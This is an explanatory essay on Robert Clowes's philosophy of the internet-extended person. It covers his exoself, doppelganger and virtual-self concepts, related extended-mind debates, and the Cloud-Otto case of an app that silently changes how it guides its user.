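# Robert Clowes on the internet-extended person: exoself or doppelganger

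## What does Clowes mean by a virtual self, an exoself and a doppelganger?

Robert Clowes, a philosopher at Universidade Nova de Lisboa, studies how the tools people think with, from paper notebooks to smartphones, affect their minds and their sense of who they are. He edited *The Mind-Technology Problem*, a collection of essays on minds, selves and the artefacts of this century, with Klaus Gärtner and Inês Hipólito. In *The Internet Extended Person* (2020), he asks when online systems extend their users as persons and when they only seem to.

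Clowes uses "exoself" and "doppelganger" for technologies such as digital assistants, social media feeds, photo archives and fitness trackers. He calls one of these an exoself if it really is part of who its user is, and a doppelganger if it only seems to be and also weakens the user's control over their own life. The "virtual self", the subject of a chapter he published in 2015, belongs to a different debate, about whether selves exist at all.

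### Otto's notebook

Clowes's 2020 paper draws on the extended mind thesis. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind if they play the right role. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to keep the plans and facts that his brain no longer retains. When Otto needs one of them, he looks it up, believes it and acts on it. The notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Clark and Chalmers think that whether something is part of the mind depends on its role, not its location, so they consider the notebook part of Otto's mind and not just an aid to it.

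Without limits, the thesis would count every timetable or encyclopedia a person consulted as part of that person's mind. Clark and Chalmers therefore set conditions, which philosophers have nicknamed "trust and glue". As Clowes lists them, the notebook has to be a constant in Otto's life, so that he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He has to be able to get the information directly and easily, and he has to endorse it automatically when he finds it. The 1998 paper also required that Otto had consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and that it was in the notebook because he had. Clowes mentions this only in a note, because he follows Clark's later statement of the conditions.

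Leaving out the condition of past endorsement makes a large difference online. Otto wrote every line of his notebook, but someone who checks a restaurant's opening hours on a phone and sets off at once can meet the other conditions without having seen the information before, let alone endorsed it. Chalmers wrote in 2007 that his iPhone had already taken over central functions of his brain, including part of his memory, his arithmetic and even some of his daydreaming. Clowes agrees that phones and trackers seem to meet the conditions easily, and adds, "But perhaps too easily!" If whatever a person habitually consults and believes becomes part of their mind, the mind includes so much that the thesis looks absurd, a problem philosophers call cognitive bloat.

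### Minds and persons

Clowes starts by assuming that a system can be part of someone's mind, in the full sense that Clark and Chalmers intended, without being part of who that person is. He doesn't argue for this at length, but he draws some support from the body. The body rapidly replaces cells as they die, yet people go on treating themselves and each other as the same beings, and some systems of the brain and body do more than others to keep a person continuous and coherent. The reflexes that keep someone upright on a bus presumably matter less than the memory of their childhood. If systems inside the body contribute unequally, it would be odd for everything outside it to contribute equally.

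Clowes takes his definition of a person from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. For Locke, a person is an intelligent being that thinks and reflects, and that can regard itself as "the same thinking thing in different times and places". This definition makes it possible to ask more exactly under what circumstances parts of the internet contribute to the psychological processes by which someone recognizes themselves as the same being over time.

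Locke's definition is contested because it leaves the body out. Eric Olson, one of its best-known opponents, holds that persons are animals, meaning complete organisms. Fonseca and Goncalves (2015) explain his view in their introduction to *Philosophical Perspectives on the Self*, which also contains Clowes's chapter on the virtual self. If Olson is right, a phone can't be part of a person, however much the person relies on it to remember things. In the chapter after Olson's, Rui Vieira da Cunha objects with a case in which inorganic parts replace organic ones, and thinks Olson would have to change his concept of an organism substantially to account for it. Clowes doesn't enter this dispute in the 2020 paper, so a reader who sides with Olson can accept all of Clowes's claims about phones and minds and still deny that anyone has an exoself.

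Clowes uses "self" and "person" more or less interchangeably, with a preference for "person" because writers use it a little more rigorously. He does insist on separating three questions that both words invite:

- *Personal identity*: what makes someone one and the same person over time? Clowes asks what makes him the man who worked for an internet company in the East End of London twenty years earlier, or the teenager who hoped to be a jazz fusion guitarist.
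- *Self-constitution*: what parts does a person consist of, and how do those parts form a more or less coherent whole?
- *Sense of self*: who does a person take themselves to be? People can get this wrong.

Ideally, what a person consists of would guarantee their identity over time, and both would inform their sense of who they are. But people can fail to notice damage to what holds them together as a person. In a note, Clowes gives the example of a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had Korsakoff syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory. The patient did not realize that anything was missing until someone pressed him. Clowes suggests that people cut off from memories they keep online might likewise lose something of themselves without feeling it. Asking users whether they would feel diminished without their phones is therefore an obvious test for exoselves, but not a sufficient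 one. Clowes also distinguishes contributions to a person's life story, to their skills and to their capacity to regulate themselves.

### The exoself

The word "exoself" comes from Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which some characters live as software. An exoself is a program that runs outside such a digital mind and supervises it. It supplies the mind with information, monitors and alters its mental states, and controls its virtual surroundings as desired.

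Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the word "exoself" from the novel and applied it to people with bodies. In *Post-Human Design* (2021), a chapter that Clowes read before publication, Sandberg describes writing a paper at a conference in Beijing in 2006, when Chinese censorship interfered with his use of Wikipedia and made him notice how constantly he had been checking it. In his slides for *The Exoself and the future* (2018), he defines exoselves as systems "linked to the self in a cooperative way", which extend the mind and the body. He suggests that phones, wearable devices and other networked gadgets may already be turning into something like exoselves.

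Clowes defines an exoself more narrowly than Sandberg does, as something outside the organism that makes a major contribution to who someone is as an individual human being, or to their sense of who they are. A bicycle that extends its rider's body in a cooperative way would meet Sandberg's definition, but it would meet Clowes's only if cycling had become part of who the rider was.

Clowes's wording also omits Sandberg's word "cooperative", and the rest of the paper depends on that omission. If an exoself had to be cooperative, a system that worked against its user would be excluded by definition. Clowes thinks there is a good deal to investigate in such systems, because a system can be deeply embedded in someone's life and feel like part of them without cooperating. The worry is older than his paper. Sandberg quotes a passage from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) in which a man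 has so many threads of thought running outside his head that he sometimes doubts he is still human. The threads tell him that they like a woman called Annette, and he briefly wonders whether anyone could be hacking them.

The "or" in Clowes's definition is a weakness, because contributing to who someone is and contributing to their sense of who they are bear on different questions on his own list. An app that gave its user a flattering but false picture of themselves would contribute heavily to their sense of self, so it would meet the definition as written. Clowes might reply that such an app is a doppelganger, but he goes on to define doppelgangers by their effect on a person's coherence and agency, and a false self-image need not damage either.

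### The doppelganger

Clowes calls a system a doppelganger if it appears to be an exoself but might subtly undermine its user's coherence as a person or agent. He takes the word from two sources.

One source for Clowes's doppelganger is the literary tradition of the evil double, who passes for someone and acts against that person's interests. His main example is Robert Louis Stevenson's *Strange Case of Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (1886), which he chose because everybody knows it. In a note he concedes that James Hogg's 1824 novel, *The Private Memoirs and Confessions of a Justified Sinner*, fits better. Hyde is Jekyll himself, transformed by a drug he made. Hogg's sinner meets a stranger who can take on his likeness, wins his complete trust and talks him into murder, so that the sinner hardly knows which acts are his own. This is much closer to the situation Clowes has in mind, in which something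 from outside comes to be treated as part of a person.

The other source is research on self-tracking, which means recording one's steps, sleep or moods with a device. Matthias Bode and Dorthe Kristensen had already used the term "digital doppelgänger" in a study of self-trackers. Clowes cites their observation that a tool such as a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps, can take on a "rogue" character. People adopt it to regulate some activity and end up feeling that it oppresses them or limits who they take themselves to be.

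Clowes changes both of the sources he borrows from. Hogg's stranger means harm, but a doppelganger in Clowes's sense can come from a design that nobody intended to be harmful. The unhappy self-trackers feel oppressed, but Clowes doesn't require that feeling. In his central case, a man he names Cloud-Otto keeps trusting an app after it has stopped working as he wishes, without noticing the change. A wristband whose constant reminders make its owner resent it is, if anything, a poor example of a doppelganger, because the owner no longer mistakes it for a part of themselves.

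Besides exoselves and doppelgangers, Clowes lists mere avatars, the figures or profiles through which people act in online services or virtual worlds. He largely sets these aside because other writers have covered them. The philosopher Marya Schechtman, for example, argues that the avatars some people inhabit in online worlds should in some circumstances count as part of those people. Clowes admits that the boundary between avatars and the other two categories is not firm, because he thinks avatars and profiles are rapidly turning into systems that regulate people's lives offline.

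Clowes adds in a note that the three possibilities need not exclude one another. A system might start out as an avatar, become an exoself and then, because of a change in its algorithms, function as a doppelganger. For example, a runner might join an app to race strangers under a nickname. After a year, she uses it to plan her weeks and judge her progress. Then an update replaces her training goals with ones that keep her on the app for longer, and she follows them as she followed the old ones. Clowes's terms therefore describe what a system is doing in someone's life at a given time, and the term that fits an app may change after an update.

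### The virtual self

In his 2015 chapter, "The Reality of the Virtual Self as Interface to the Social World", Clowes replies to the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that nobody has ever been or had a self. Metzinger bases this claim on a theory of how the brain represents the organism it belongs to.

An animal that has to steer its body through the world does better with an up-to-date picture of that body and its condition, and the human brain builds one, called a self-model. In his *Précis* (2005) of his book *Being No One*, Metzinger says the conscious part of this model contains current bodily sensations, the present emotional situation and whatever thinking the person is aware of. In a later summary for scientists, *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (2008), he describes waking up as the organism booting the model up again.

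So far this is only a representation of a system, and a robot could have one. Metzinger thinks that an experience of being someone arises when the system cannot recognize the model as a model. He calls this transparency and illustrates it with a book in a reader's hands. A brain process that is nothing like a book represents the book, but the reader experiences only the book, not the process. Evolution had no reason to arrange things otherwise, since an animal needs to know that a wolf is near but gains nothing from knowing that its brain contains a representation of one. Metzinger argues that people likewise experience a self rather than a model of one. He predicts that if the whole organism became able to recognize its self-model as a model, the experience of selfhood would disappear.

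There is good evidence for the model. Metzinger describes an experiment that he and colleagues published in 2007, in which volunteers wore a headset that showed them their own backs, filmed from two metres behind, while someone stroked their backs for a minute. When the strokes they saw matched the strokes they felt, the volunteers often reported that the figure in front of them felt like their own body. The experimenters then blindfolded and moved them, and when asked to return to where they had been standing, they drifted toward where they had seen the figure. A mannequin's back also produced the illusion, while a delay between the seen and felt strokes weakened it. So a person's feeling of where and what they are depends on a construction that an experimenter can manipulate. That doesn't yet show that there is no self, since people can also misjudge where their hands are and still have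 hands.

Metzinger concludes that there is no self because he takes a self to be a substance, an unchangeable essence or an individual thing, and he finds nothing that fits this description. In his view, organisms exist but are not selves, and neither are self-models, which are complex brain states. He concludes that science and philosophy can safely eliminate the notion of a self.

Clowes accepts much of the model but rejects the conclusion. According to Fonseca and Goncalves, the volume's editors, he begins with the perplexing place of virtuality in theories of the mind and argues that Metzinger's approach fits into a broader framework of "virtualist representation". He had developed this framework with Ron Chrisley. In *Virtualist representation* (2012), they try to defend a moderate version of the comparison between consciousness and virtual reality. Some more extreme versions picture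 experience as an internal show, cut off from the world and from action. Others do without representations and treat experience as direct engagement with what is outside. Clowes and Chrisley include both representations and action in their account. On their view, visual experience can be rich without the brain holding a complete snapshot of the visual field at any one time. Someone looking at a crowded bookshelf can see it as full of titles without having every title in mind, because they can move their eyes to read them.

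The editors report that Clowes finds Metzinger's claims about the non-existence of the self unwarranted. The virtual self may be "real enough" to fill the roles that theories of the self require of it. Clowes regards the virtualist view as a scientific reduction of the self, while Metzinger sees it as an elimination. Physicists reduced heat to the motion of molecules without denying that heat exists, whereas chemists eliminated phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, by concluding that there was no such substance.

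Whether Metzinger has eliminated the self or explained it in other terms depends on how much of the old idea survives in the new one. When he repeats in 2008 that no selves exist, he says he means that selves are "not part of the irreducible constituents of reality". Heat isn't an irreducible constituent either, but it exists. In the same text he gives up his 2005 metaphor of people who confuse themselves with their inner picture of themselves, because an illusion needs somebody to have it, and on his theory there is nobody in the system to be fooled. His remaining disagreement with Clowes seems to be partly about what deserves the name "self". Shaun Gallagher had similarly argued in *Metzinger's matrix* (2005) that whether the self is real depends on how one defines "real", and that a self that emerges in practical action and in dealings with other people should count. Clowes seems to have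 the stronger position, because Metzinger eliminates an unchanging inner substance, and few of the theories that use the word "self" in psychology or psychiatry need one.

According to the editors, the last part of the chapter presents the virtual self as a way of making the self tractable for science, including the study of psychopathology. In a note in the 2020 paper, Clowes places the chapter among several publications in which he developed a socially situated view of the self for philosophical psychiatry, building on work about how the sense of self changes in early schizophrenia. On that view, at least part of a person's sense of self, the part that comes before any reflection, lies in the ability to attune to social situations. This also helps explain the word "interface" in the chapter's title. Metzinger uses the word for the self-model, which he describes as the interface through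 which an organism controls its own hardware, whereas the interface in Clowes's title is with the social world.

An example from Metzinger shows how the virtual self differs from an exoself. Researchers trained Japanese macaques to pull in food with a rake, and networks in the animals' brains changed as if the hand now reached to the tip of the tool. On Metzinger's account, the monkey's self-model has grown to include the rake, but the model is still inside the monkey's head. Calling the rake an exoself would be a claim about the rake itself rather than the monkey's model of it. Despite the word "virtual", this is not a theory of online profiles. The 2020 paper cites the chapter for its socially situated, non-narrative view of the self, to support the idea that people are who they are partly through skills and habits they seldom think about.

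## When does an online system become part of who someone is?

Clowes describes three ways an online system could become part of a person. It could hold some of the story they tell about their own life, supply part of a skill that makes them who they are, or help them govern themselves. Each way comes from a different theory of the self. He doesn't rank them, but he thinks any exoself on the internet will probably depend on at least one.

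### Life stories

Locke thought that a person lasts as long as their consciousness does. His successors found it hard to say what makes a consciousness continue, so they turned to psychological connections, above all memory. A woman of eighty may not remember being eight, but she remembers being fifty, at fifty she remembered being twenty, and at twenty she remembered being eight. Narrative theories add that people arrange such memories into a story. Marya Schechtman thinks the story makes someone the particular person they are, while Peter Goldie claims only that people experience their lives as stories.

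Richard Heersmink, in *Varieties of the extended self* (2020), uses the narrative theory to argue that selves can spread beyond the body. On this theory, autobiographical memories arranged as a story make up a narrative self. Some of those memories are spread over a brain and the objects or people around it, so the narrative self sometimes is too. He notes that people rely so heavily on photos, souvenirs and old concert tickets that they may be unable to recall a distant event without the object in front of them. He also cites a long-married couple who, when asked separately, could not name a show they had seen on their honeymoon more than forty years earlier. When they were asked together, the wife remembered that John Hanson was in it, and the husband came up with the title, *Desert Song*.

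Clowes lists four properties that Heersmink ascribes to a self-narrative. People rearrange its events over time, select only some of them, interpret them from their own point of view, and connect them as causes and effects. Heersmink thinks internet systems can have all four. Selection and rearrangement are easy to find in a phone's photo album, since its owner decides what to photograph, keep and show. Causal connections are harder to find, since an album can put a picture of a new flat after a picture of a leaving party, but the owner usually has to add that losing the job led to the move.

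The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that people rely on objects to the claim that they partly consist of them. A photo might trigger a memory without being any part of it. Heersmink makes this point against the psychologist William James, who counted a man's clothes, house and yacht as parts of his self because they stir the same emotions in him as his own body does. Heersmink replies that causal influence alone shows only that the self depends on its surroundings. For objects to be parts of the self, he argues, person and object must keep changing each other. By that standard, an album that someone keeps captioning and rearranging is more likely to qualify than a postcard in a drawer, which probably doesn't.

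### Skills

An online system can also become part of who someone is through their skills, without the need for a story. Clowes thinks that much of what people are never reaches conscious reflection, and that a theory that left this out would describe only a small part of a person. He imagines an architect whose abilities have come to depend on design software. If she lost the software, she might feel that she could no longer think, imagine or be herself as she used to. Clowes suggests that this loss could go deeper than losing a store of digital memories.

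Clowes takes a stranger example from Andy Clark's *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003). A man has used a program called the MamboBot since he was five, and for three and a half decades it has fed his "taste for the weird and exotic". When it stops working, he feels flat and uninspired for several months before he notices the failure. For Clowes, this shows how a system could contribute to someone's identity without the person thinking about it.

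But the architect does something with her software, and could say what, whereas the MamboBot finds things and shows them to its user, whose choices change as a result. Clowes notes that the man customized the bot only "passively". It's odd to call this a capability of his, since a taste that someone else's program has been shaping since childhood might as easily be the result of outside influence.

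### Self-regulation

The third theory comes from Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that persons have attitudes towards their own desires. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and wish she didn't. Michael Bratman added that people organize themselves over time by reflecting on their projects, making plans and sticking to them. Clowes calls this capacity strong agency, and thinks a tool could extend a person by supporting it.

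People already regulate their moods with music players and their days with planning apps and step counters. This isn't quite enough for Frankfurt's purposes, because a tool that extended strong agency would also have to help its user decide what kind of person she wants to be. An alarm clock, for example, gets its owner out of bed but doesn't help her decide whether she wants to be someone who rises at six. Clowes leaves open how many self-tracking devices help with such decisions. He also quotes Sandberg, who hopes that these devices can promote virtue but warns that they "can easily backfire" when they ignore a person's wider circumstances.

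### Sandberg without Wikipedia

Clowes uses the three routes to consider whether Sandberg lost part of himself when censorship interrupted his use of Wikipedia for a few days in Beijing in 2006. Few people need the internet from hour to hour to remember who they are, so Sandberg's life story was probably intact. He could also still reflect on his aims and govern himself. (Clowes adds in a note that moving to China might have been different, because Sandberg could have lost access to photo albums stored with Google or dropped projects for fear of surveillance.) The remaining route is skill, and looking things up is part of how Sandberg works. Clowes concludes that the interruption probably compromised Sandberg's sense of himself somewhat, and that on this approach Wikipedia counts as part of his exoself.

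Sandberg's case is rightly classed as one of skill, but it doesn't follow that Wikipedia was part of him. Heersmink and John Sutton (2018), in *Cognition and the Web*, exclude Wikipedia and most other online resources from their users' extended cognitive systems. They point out that most of what people do on the web moves information only from the page to the reader. If Wikipedia isn't part of Sandberg's mind, it would be strange for a mental skill to make it part of his person. Swimming can be central to who someone is, and it requires water, but the water isn't part of the swimmer. Sandberg's way of working may likewise be part of who he is, with Wikipedia as something it requires.

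### Why the older tests don't settle it

Clark and Chalmers doubted in 1998 that the internet would meet their own conditions. In 2012, Paul Smart could still object that a reader had to scroll through a whole web page to find one fact. Clowes thinks smartphones have removed most of that difficulty, which leaves the conditions too easy to meet.

Restoring the requirement of past endorsement would make them stricter, but it creates a problem. Heersmink and Sutton retell David Ludwig's example of a woman named Laura, who updates one fact in a Wikipedia entry but not another, and later forgets which. When she looks them up, she finds and uses both in the same way. Requiring past endorsement would make only the fact she updated one of her beliefs, although the thesis was supposed to depend on the role that information plays now. Ludwig therefore drops the requirement and accepts the explosion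 in the number of things people believe, which Clark had wanted to avoid.

Kim Sterelny thinks the mistake comes earlier, in treating useful things as parts of minds by default. He regards most of them as scaffolding, a common store of tools and representations that anyone can use. Clowes illustrates this with a forgetful commuter who always has the London Tube map to hand, reads it easily and believes it at once. Clowes says she could meet all four of the original conditions, but that can't be right, because the map would show the same lines even if she had never endorsed them. Millions of other passengers use the same map in much the same way and contribute nothing to it, so it seems wrong to call it part of her mind or anyone else's.

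Sterelny therefore adds two conditions. The user must have adapted the tool to their own mind, which he calls individualization, and must have come to rely on those adaptations, which he calls entrenchment. A commuter who had drawn her own map, showing which carriage stops nearest each exit, and who planned every journey by it, would come much closer to meeting them. The conditions exclude the Tube map, but Clowes doubts that they exclude online systems such as social media, which can meet them because using a service normally involves having a personal profile.

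A more recent repair, in Oliveira's *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (2025), addresses AI by adding a condition called maintainability. After adopting a tool, people must keep judging whether it is reliable, accessible and trustworthy, and must be able to stop using it if it isn't. Otto's notebook stays as he left it, but an AI system can change its user's preferences. Oliveira cites research in which music recommendations shifted listeners' tastes although nobody had designed them to. The condition is in tension with the requirement that users believe a tool automatically, but someone can meet both by trusting individual answers and reviewing the tool from time to time. Maintainability is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't address bloat, because the commuter can stop using the Tube map whenever she likes, so the map meets this condition too.

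Heersmink and Sutton give up on a yes-or-no test altogether. They think the usual criteria are matters of degree, and that it is more useful to ask how tightly a person and a tool work together. Heersmink had proposed eight dimensions for this in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (2015):

- *Information flow*: a traffic sign informs a driver, a diary returns what its owner wrote, and a sum on paper goes back and forth many times.
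- *Reliability*: is the information there when the user needs it?
- *Durability*: people may use a recipe once and a calendar for years.
- *Trust*: does the user take the information to be true, with or without checking it?
- *Procedural transparency*: can the user operate the tool without attending to it?
- *Informational transparency*: how easily does the user understand what it shows?
- *Individualization*: a timetable serves anybody, a diary only its owner.
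- *Transformation*: how far has the tool changed the way its user thinks? Clowes relates this to Sterelny's entrenchment.

On this approach, most of the web is scaffolding, though Heersmink and Sutton allow that some highly personalized applications on wearable devices may already be capable of deep integration.

Clowes finds the dimensions useful for describing a tool but denies that adding them up could identify an exoself, because that depends on what the tool is for. A man might use a parking app every day for ten years, with his number plate, permit and usual streets saved in it, and still be the same person if the town abolished parking fees and he no longer needed it. The dimensions also matter to different extents on different routes. Being able to use a tool without thinking about it matters more to someone following a map through traffic than to someone reviewing her own habits,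 who needs to be able to stop and think.

This is a good reason not to judge personhood by a score. It is a weak objection to Heersmink and Sutton, who were asking about cognition and didn't want a dividing line. Function alone isn't enough either. A shopping list serves a plan, a fridge magnet may recall a holiday, and a potato peeler supports a skill, so if every tool with the right kind of function counted, the bloat would return, this time in persons. Clowes needs both the right function and enough integration. His definition requires a "major contribution" to who someone is, but he doesn't explain how to tell whether a contribution is major.

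### Talia's three tools

Clowes brings the routes together in an invented character, Talia, who drives a three-wheeled taxi in Lisbon and gives tours of the city. She keeps a list of favourite places in Google Maps, built up over a long time, and uses the app to find the quickest or most scenic way through changing traffic. Her skill as a guide now depends on the app. The case for counting it as part of her is stronger than it was for Sandberg, because she made the list herself, as Otto wrote his notebook. But the street plan and traffic data are as public as the Tube map, so the best candidate for a part of Talia is her list, not Google Maps as a whole.

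Her photos illustrate the narrative route. She often takes a dozen or more a day, tags them, sends them to friends, reads the comments and carefully chooses which to keep on show. Her phone also suggests old pictures, chosen partly by software and partly by what her friends have liked, and she has noticed that these can affect her thoughts for the rest of the day.

An archive like this can shape a person's story as well as preserve it. People with depression often tell a narrow, repetitive story in which they have never been good at anything. If Talia came to see herself this way, a dated picture of her first day with the taxi, with her friends' congratulations underneath, would be evidence to the contrary. She could also pin the picture to the top of her profile to remind herself and everyone else of the person she wants to be. But she could just as easily leave out every bad year, so the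 archive can help her understand herself or help her avoid doing so.

She uses a calendar, task lists and a Fitbit for self-regulation. She sets a daily step goal, competes with friends to reach it and reviews the results. Clowes thinks fluent use matters less here than whether she can see how well the devices serve her goals, a property he calls reflective transparency.

### Would she still be Talia?

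Clowes concludes that Talia's reliance on these tools largely makes her who she is, and that without them "she would not be the same person". That phrase can refer to numerical identity, being one and the same individual over time, or to character, as when friends say that a man hasn't been the same person since his divorce.

Suppose that Talia loses her phone and has no backup. If Clowes meant numerical identity, she would become a different person without Talia's obligations, and recovering the phone would presumably bring the original Talia back. Nothing in the example supports this. Even the memory-based theories that Clowes draws on count against it, because she still remembers yesterday and last summer, and these memories connect her to her past. The claim would be more plausible for someone with advanced dementia whose recordings provided most of that connection. Heersmink cites research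 on multimedia biographies of people with Alzheimer's disease, in which participants and their families saw the recordings as a way of preserving the patient's personhood.

Talia's example is compatible with both answers to Clowes's question about what a person consists of. Robert Wilson accepts that mental states can extend beyond the body but denies that their owners do. On his view, which Heersmink summarizes, a belief may be spread over a brain and a notebook and still belong to an individual who ends at the skin. Talia would then be an organism that finds its way partly by phone. Heersmink answers that critics like Wilson are defending the subject of experience, which he never claimed extends beyond the body. His claim is about the narrative self, or who someone is, which he distinguishes from the person, or what someone is. This answers the objection to Heersmink's thesis, but it helps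 Clowes less, because Clowes makes his claim about persons and doesn't separate them from selves.

The difference could have practical consequences. Clowes mentions a paper in which Carter and Palermos ask whether stealing a smartphone might be closer to assault than to theft. It might be if the phone is part of Talia. But if she only needs it to be the guide she is, stealing it is more like stealing a violinist's violin, which is cruel but still theft.

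The example is strongest on the remaining question, who Talia takes herself to be, although this is partly because Clowes wrote the answer into the story. There is some evidence from real phone users in a 2015 study Heersmink cites, in which people separated from their iPhones felt anxious and felt that their identity had shrunk, though some of that anxiety could have been about missed calls. Heersmink also describes experiments by Strohminger and Nichols, who used scenarios such as brain transplants and reincarnation to ask people which properties are most essential to a self. The participants consistently chose moral traits such as honesty and loyalty ahead of memories and desires. Most of them would presumably say that Talia was still Talia if she lost her maps and photos but remained as honest and loyal as before.

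So Clowes can reasonably say that losing the tools could change Talia's character, her abilities and her picture of herself. That is a substantial loss, but a divorce or a new job can change someone as much, and few people would call a job part of the person who holds it. For the tools to count as an exoself, Clowes must also claim that they are parts of her. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker found this claim unacceptable because people pick up and put down artefacts all day, so a person would become a series of temporary hybrids, an organism with a notebook at one moment and without it the next. Heersmink replies that the things people remember with are often quite stable, and that a souvenir or a photo can keep its content for decades while the body and its memory change. This reply works well for a printed photograph, but Talia's maps and reminders run on software that a company can change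 overnight.

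## When does a trusted system turn into a doppelganger?

Clowes's main example of a doppelganger begins with an overnight change of this kind. Cloud-Otto is a modern version of Clark and Chalmers's Otto who lives in New York and keeps his plans and beliefs on a smartphone. An app called WeGo manages his outings. He has given it a list of his ten favourite places, and it records when he last visited each one and how many stars he gave the visit. Every day it emails him a destination and guides him there with spoken directions. After he visits the Museum of Modern Art, for example, the museum drops to the bottom of the list and he won't return for nine days, not counting Sundays, when WeGo reminds him to go to church.

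Then the company upgrades the service. It emails Cloud-Otto the new terms, but he is busy and doesn't read them properly. Unless he opts out or pays for a subscription, he now gets "WeGo basic", which replaces his ten favourites with those of visitors to the city. Each day it picks the attraction that visitors rated highest over the past week, and so far this has always been the Empire State Building. Cloud-Otto goes there day after day without knowing that the app has dropped his own list.

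Clowes doesn't explain why Cloud-Otto fails to notice, but the original Otto's Alzheimer's disease is presumably the reason. The example is extreme, because someone with a good memory would soon become suspicious. But anyone could miss a smaller change, such as a map that starts to favour streets with advertisers' shops on them.

In Clowes's view, the upgraded app still passes the tests for an extended mind. Cloud-Otto always has it with him, gets its answers easily and believes them at once. He has adapted it to himself and built his habits around it, as Sterelny requires. It would also score highly on Heersmink and Sutton's dimensions, since he trusts it, uses it fluently and exchanges much information with it. Clowes admits in a note that Cloud-Otto never learns that the list has changed, which is important information, but he thinks the other information they exchange is enough.

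This slightly overstates how well the app meets the conditions. After the upgrade Cloud-Otto's list no longer does anything, so he can hardly be relying on it, and the app arguably fails Sterelny's condition of entrenchment. It also fails the 1998 condition of past endorsement, because Cloud-Otto never endorsed the visitors' ratings. But neither condition depends on whether he could find out that his list had gone.

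Clowes thinks that question is decisive. He finds it very odd to count WeGo as part of Cloud-Otto when Cloud-Otto can't control it or even notice that it has stopped doing what he wanted. If someone still insists that the app is part of Cloud-Otto's mind, Clowes thinks it becomes hard to see Cloud-Otto as a coherent agent, because he means to visit ten places while a supposed part of his own mind keeps sending him to one.

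### Two kinds of transparency

Clowes explains his verdict by separating two properties that are both called transparency. A tool has transparency-in-use when it is so familiar that its user can ignore it. In Martin Heidegger's example, a craftsman at work attends to what he is hammering and not to the hammer. Reflective transparency is the degree to which a system lets its user see how it produces what it shows. It usually comes from settings that let the user decide what to see and when. A system that hides most of this process is reflectively opaque.

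Transparency-in-use and reflective transparency often conflict, because someone absorbed in using a tool isn't examining it. But the same tool can have both at different times. The craftsman can stop and look at a hammer whose head has come loose, and a driver who follows spoken directions through traffic can check that evening whether the app was avoiding toll roads. Clowes accepts that no interface reveals everything about how it works, so reflective transparency is always a matter of degree. WeGo has very little of it, despite being highly transparent in use.

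From here the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Persons are strong agents. They can judge their own desires, make plans and correct themselves over time.
2. They can do this only if at least some of what guides their behaviour is open to their inspection and, in principle, their control.
3. Things outside the body have long helped with this. People tie knots in string, write plans down or leave the rubbish bag by the door so that they remember to take it out.
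4. A system that guides someone's behaviour while hiding how it works prevents them from checking it against their plans and correcting it.
5. Such a system undermines a capacity that is central to being a person, so it can't count as part of the person who uses it.
6. Cloud-Otto relies on WeGo as if it were part of him, but it guides his days by a rule that he can neither see nor correct. It is therefore a doppelganger.

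The fifth step needs more defence than it gets. Most people would say that a drinker's craving is his own even if it wrecks his plans. Frankfurt's theory helps somewhat, since he holds that an addict who wishes he had no craving is moved by a force other than his own will. Clowes similarly suggests that highly opaque and autonomous systems may be outside influences on the will. Readers who still think the craving belongs to the addict can agree that WeGo harms Cloud-Otto, but they have no reason yet to deny that WeGo is part of him.

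### Brains are opaque too

Clowes himself raises a more serious objection. Nobody can inspect how their own memory works; people remember a name without knowing how it came to mind. If a thing's role matters and its location doesn't, as the parity principle holds, it seems unfair to require that people be able to inspect how their phone works when they can't do the same with their brain.

In *What "Extended Me" Knows*, Clark (2015) goes further and argues that scrutinizing a device counts against its being part of the mind. People don't normally encounter their own memory as an object and wonder whether to rely on it. The more carefully Otto checks his notebook, the more it looks like equipment rather than memory. But if he never checks it, some philosophers would deny that it gives him knowledge, because they think knowledge must come from an ability of the knower.

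Clark proposes that the brain does the checking without its owner's awareness. On the theory he favours, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and weights each source by its estimated reliability, so it relies less on sight in fog. He adapts an example from Duncan Pritchard about a man named Temp, whose thermometer is broken but whose beliefs about the temperature are true because a hidden helper adjusts the room to match the reading. In Clark's version the helper takes Wednesdays off, and a second Temp might learn to ignore the thermometer on Wednesdays without noticing that she does. The same mechanisms could assess Otto's notebook, so Clark concludes that a device can extend a mind without any conscious scrutiny. He calls such scrutiny "icing on the cake" as far as having a mind goes, though he thinks it is valuable, for instance when a calculator's answer is far from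 a rough estimate.

This works well for thermometers, which can be right or wrong, but it may not help Cloud-Otto. WeGo gives the Empire State Building as the day's destination and directs him there as accurately as ever. Only the choice of destination has changed, so his brain has no false reading to learn from.

Orestis Palermos, in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, requires more than Clark does, but not constant checking. He thinks people may trust their faculties without being able to give reasons, as long as nothing seems wrong. They may do so because their faculties are connected, so they would notice and respond if something did go wrong. He borrows a case from John Greco in which a brain lesion reliably causes the patient to believe that he has a brain lesion. The belief is true, but Palermos denies that it is knowledge because it is so strange in light of everything else the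 patient thinks.

Clark rejects even this demand, because he takes it to mean that people must be able to become conscious of the problem. Yet it is a good way to reconcile parity with the worry about WeGo, since it applies equally to brains and phones. The mechanism can stay hidden as long as its failures show up somewhere. A false memory often clashes with other memories, with photographs or with what friends say, but Cloud-Otto may have no record of his outings except the one in the app. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Extended Epistemology*, Carter and Kallestrup propose a related condition, that the endorsement of a resource's reliability must not be circular. This rules out using Otto's notebook to confirm its own reliability, or WeGo's log to check WeGo.

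Gloria Andrada rejects parity as a guide to how much checking a device needs. In her chapter of *The Mind-Technology Problem*, which Clowes co-edited, she points out that people can mostly rely on their senses without checking them, because evolution has tested them over a very long time, but this doesn't justify relying on a device in the same way. How much active checking a device needs depends on the user, the technology and the society around them, including whether manufacturers keep to accepted standards. In Cloud-Otto's case, a poor memory and an app that its makers can rewrite both increase the need for checking, and notifying him of changes by email leaves all the checking to him. A rule that such changes take effect only when the user agrees would spare him much of it.

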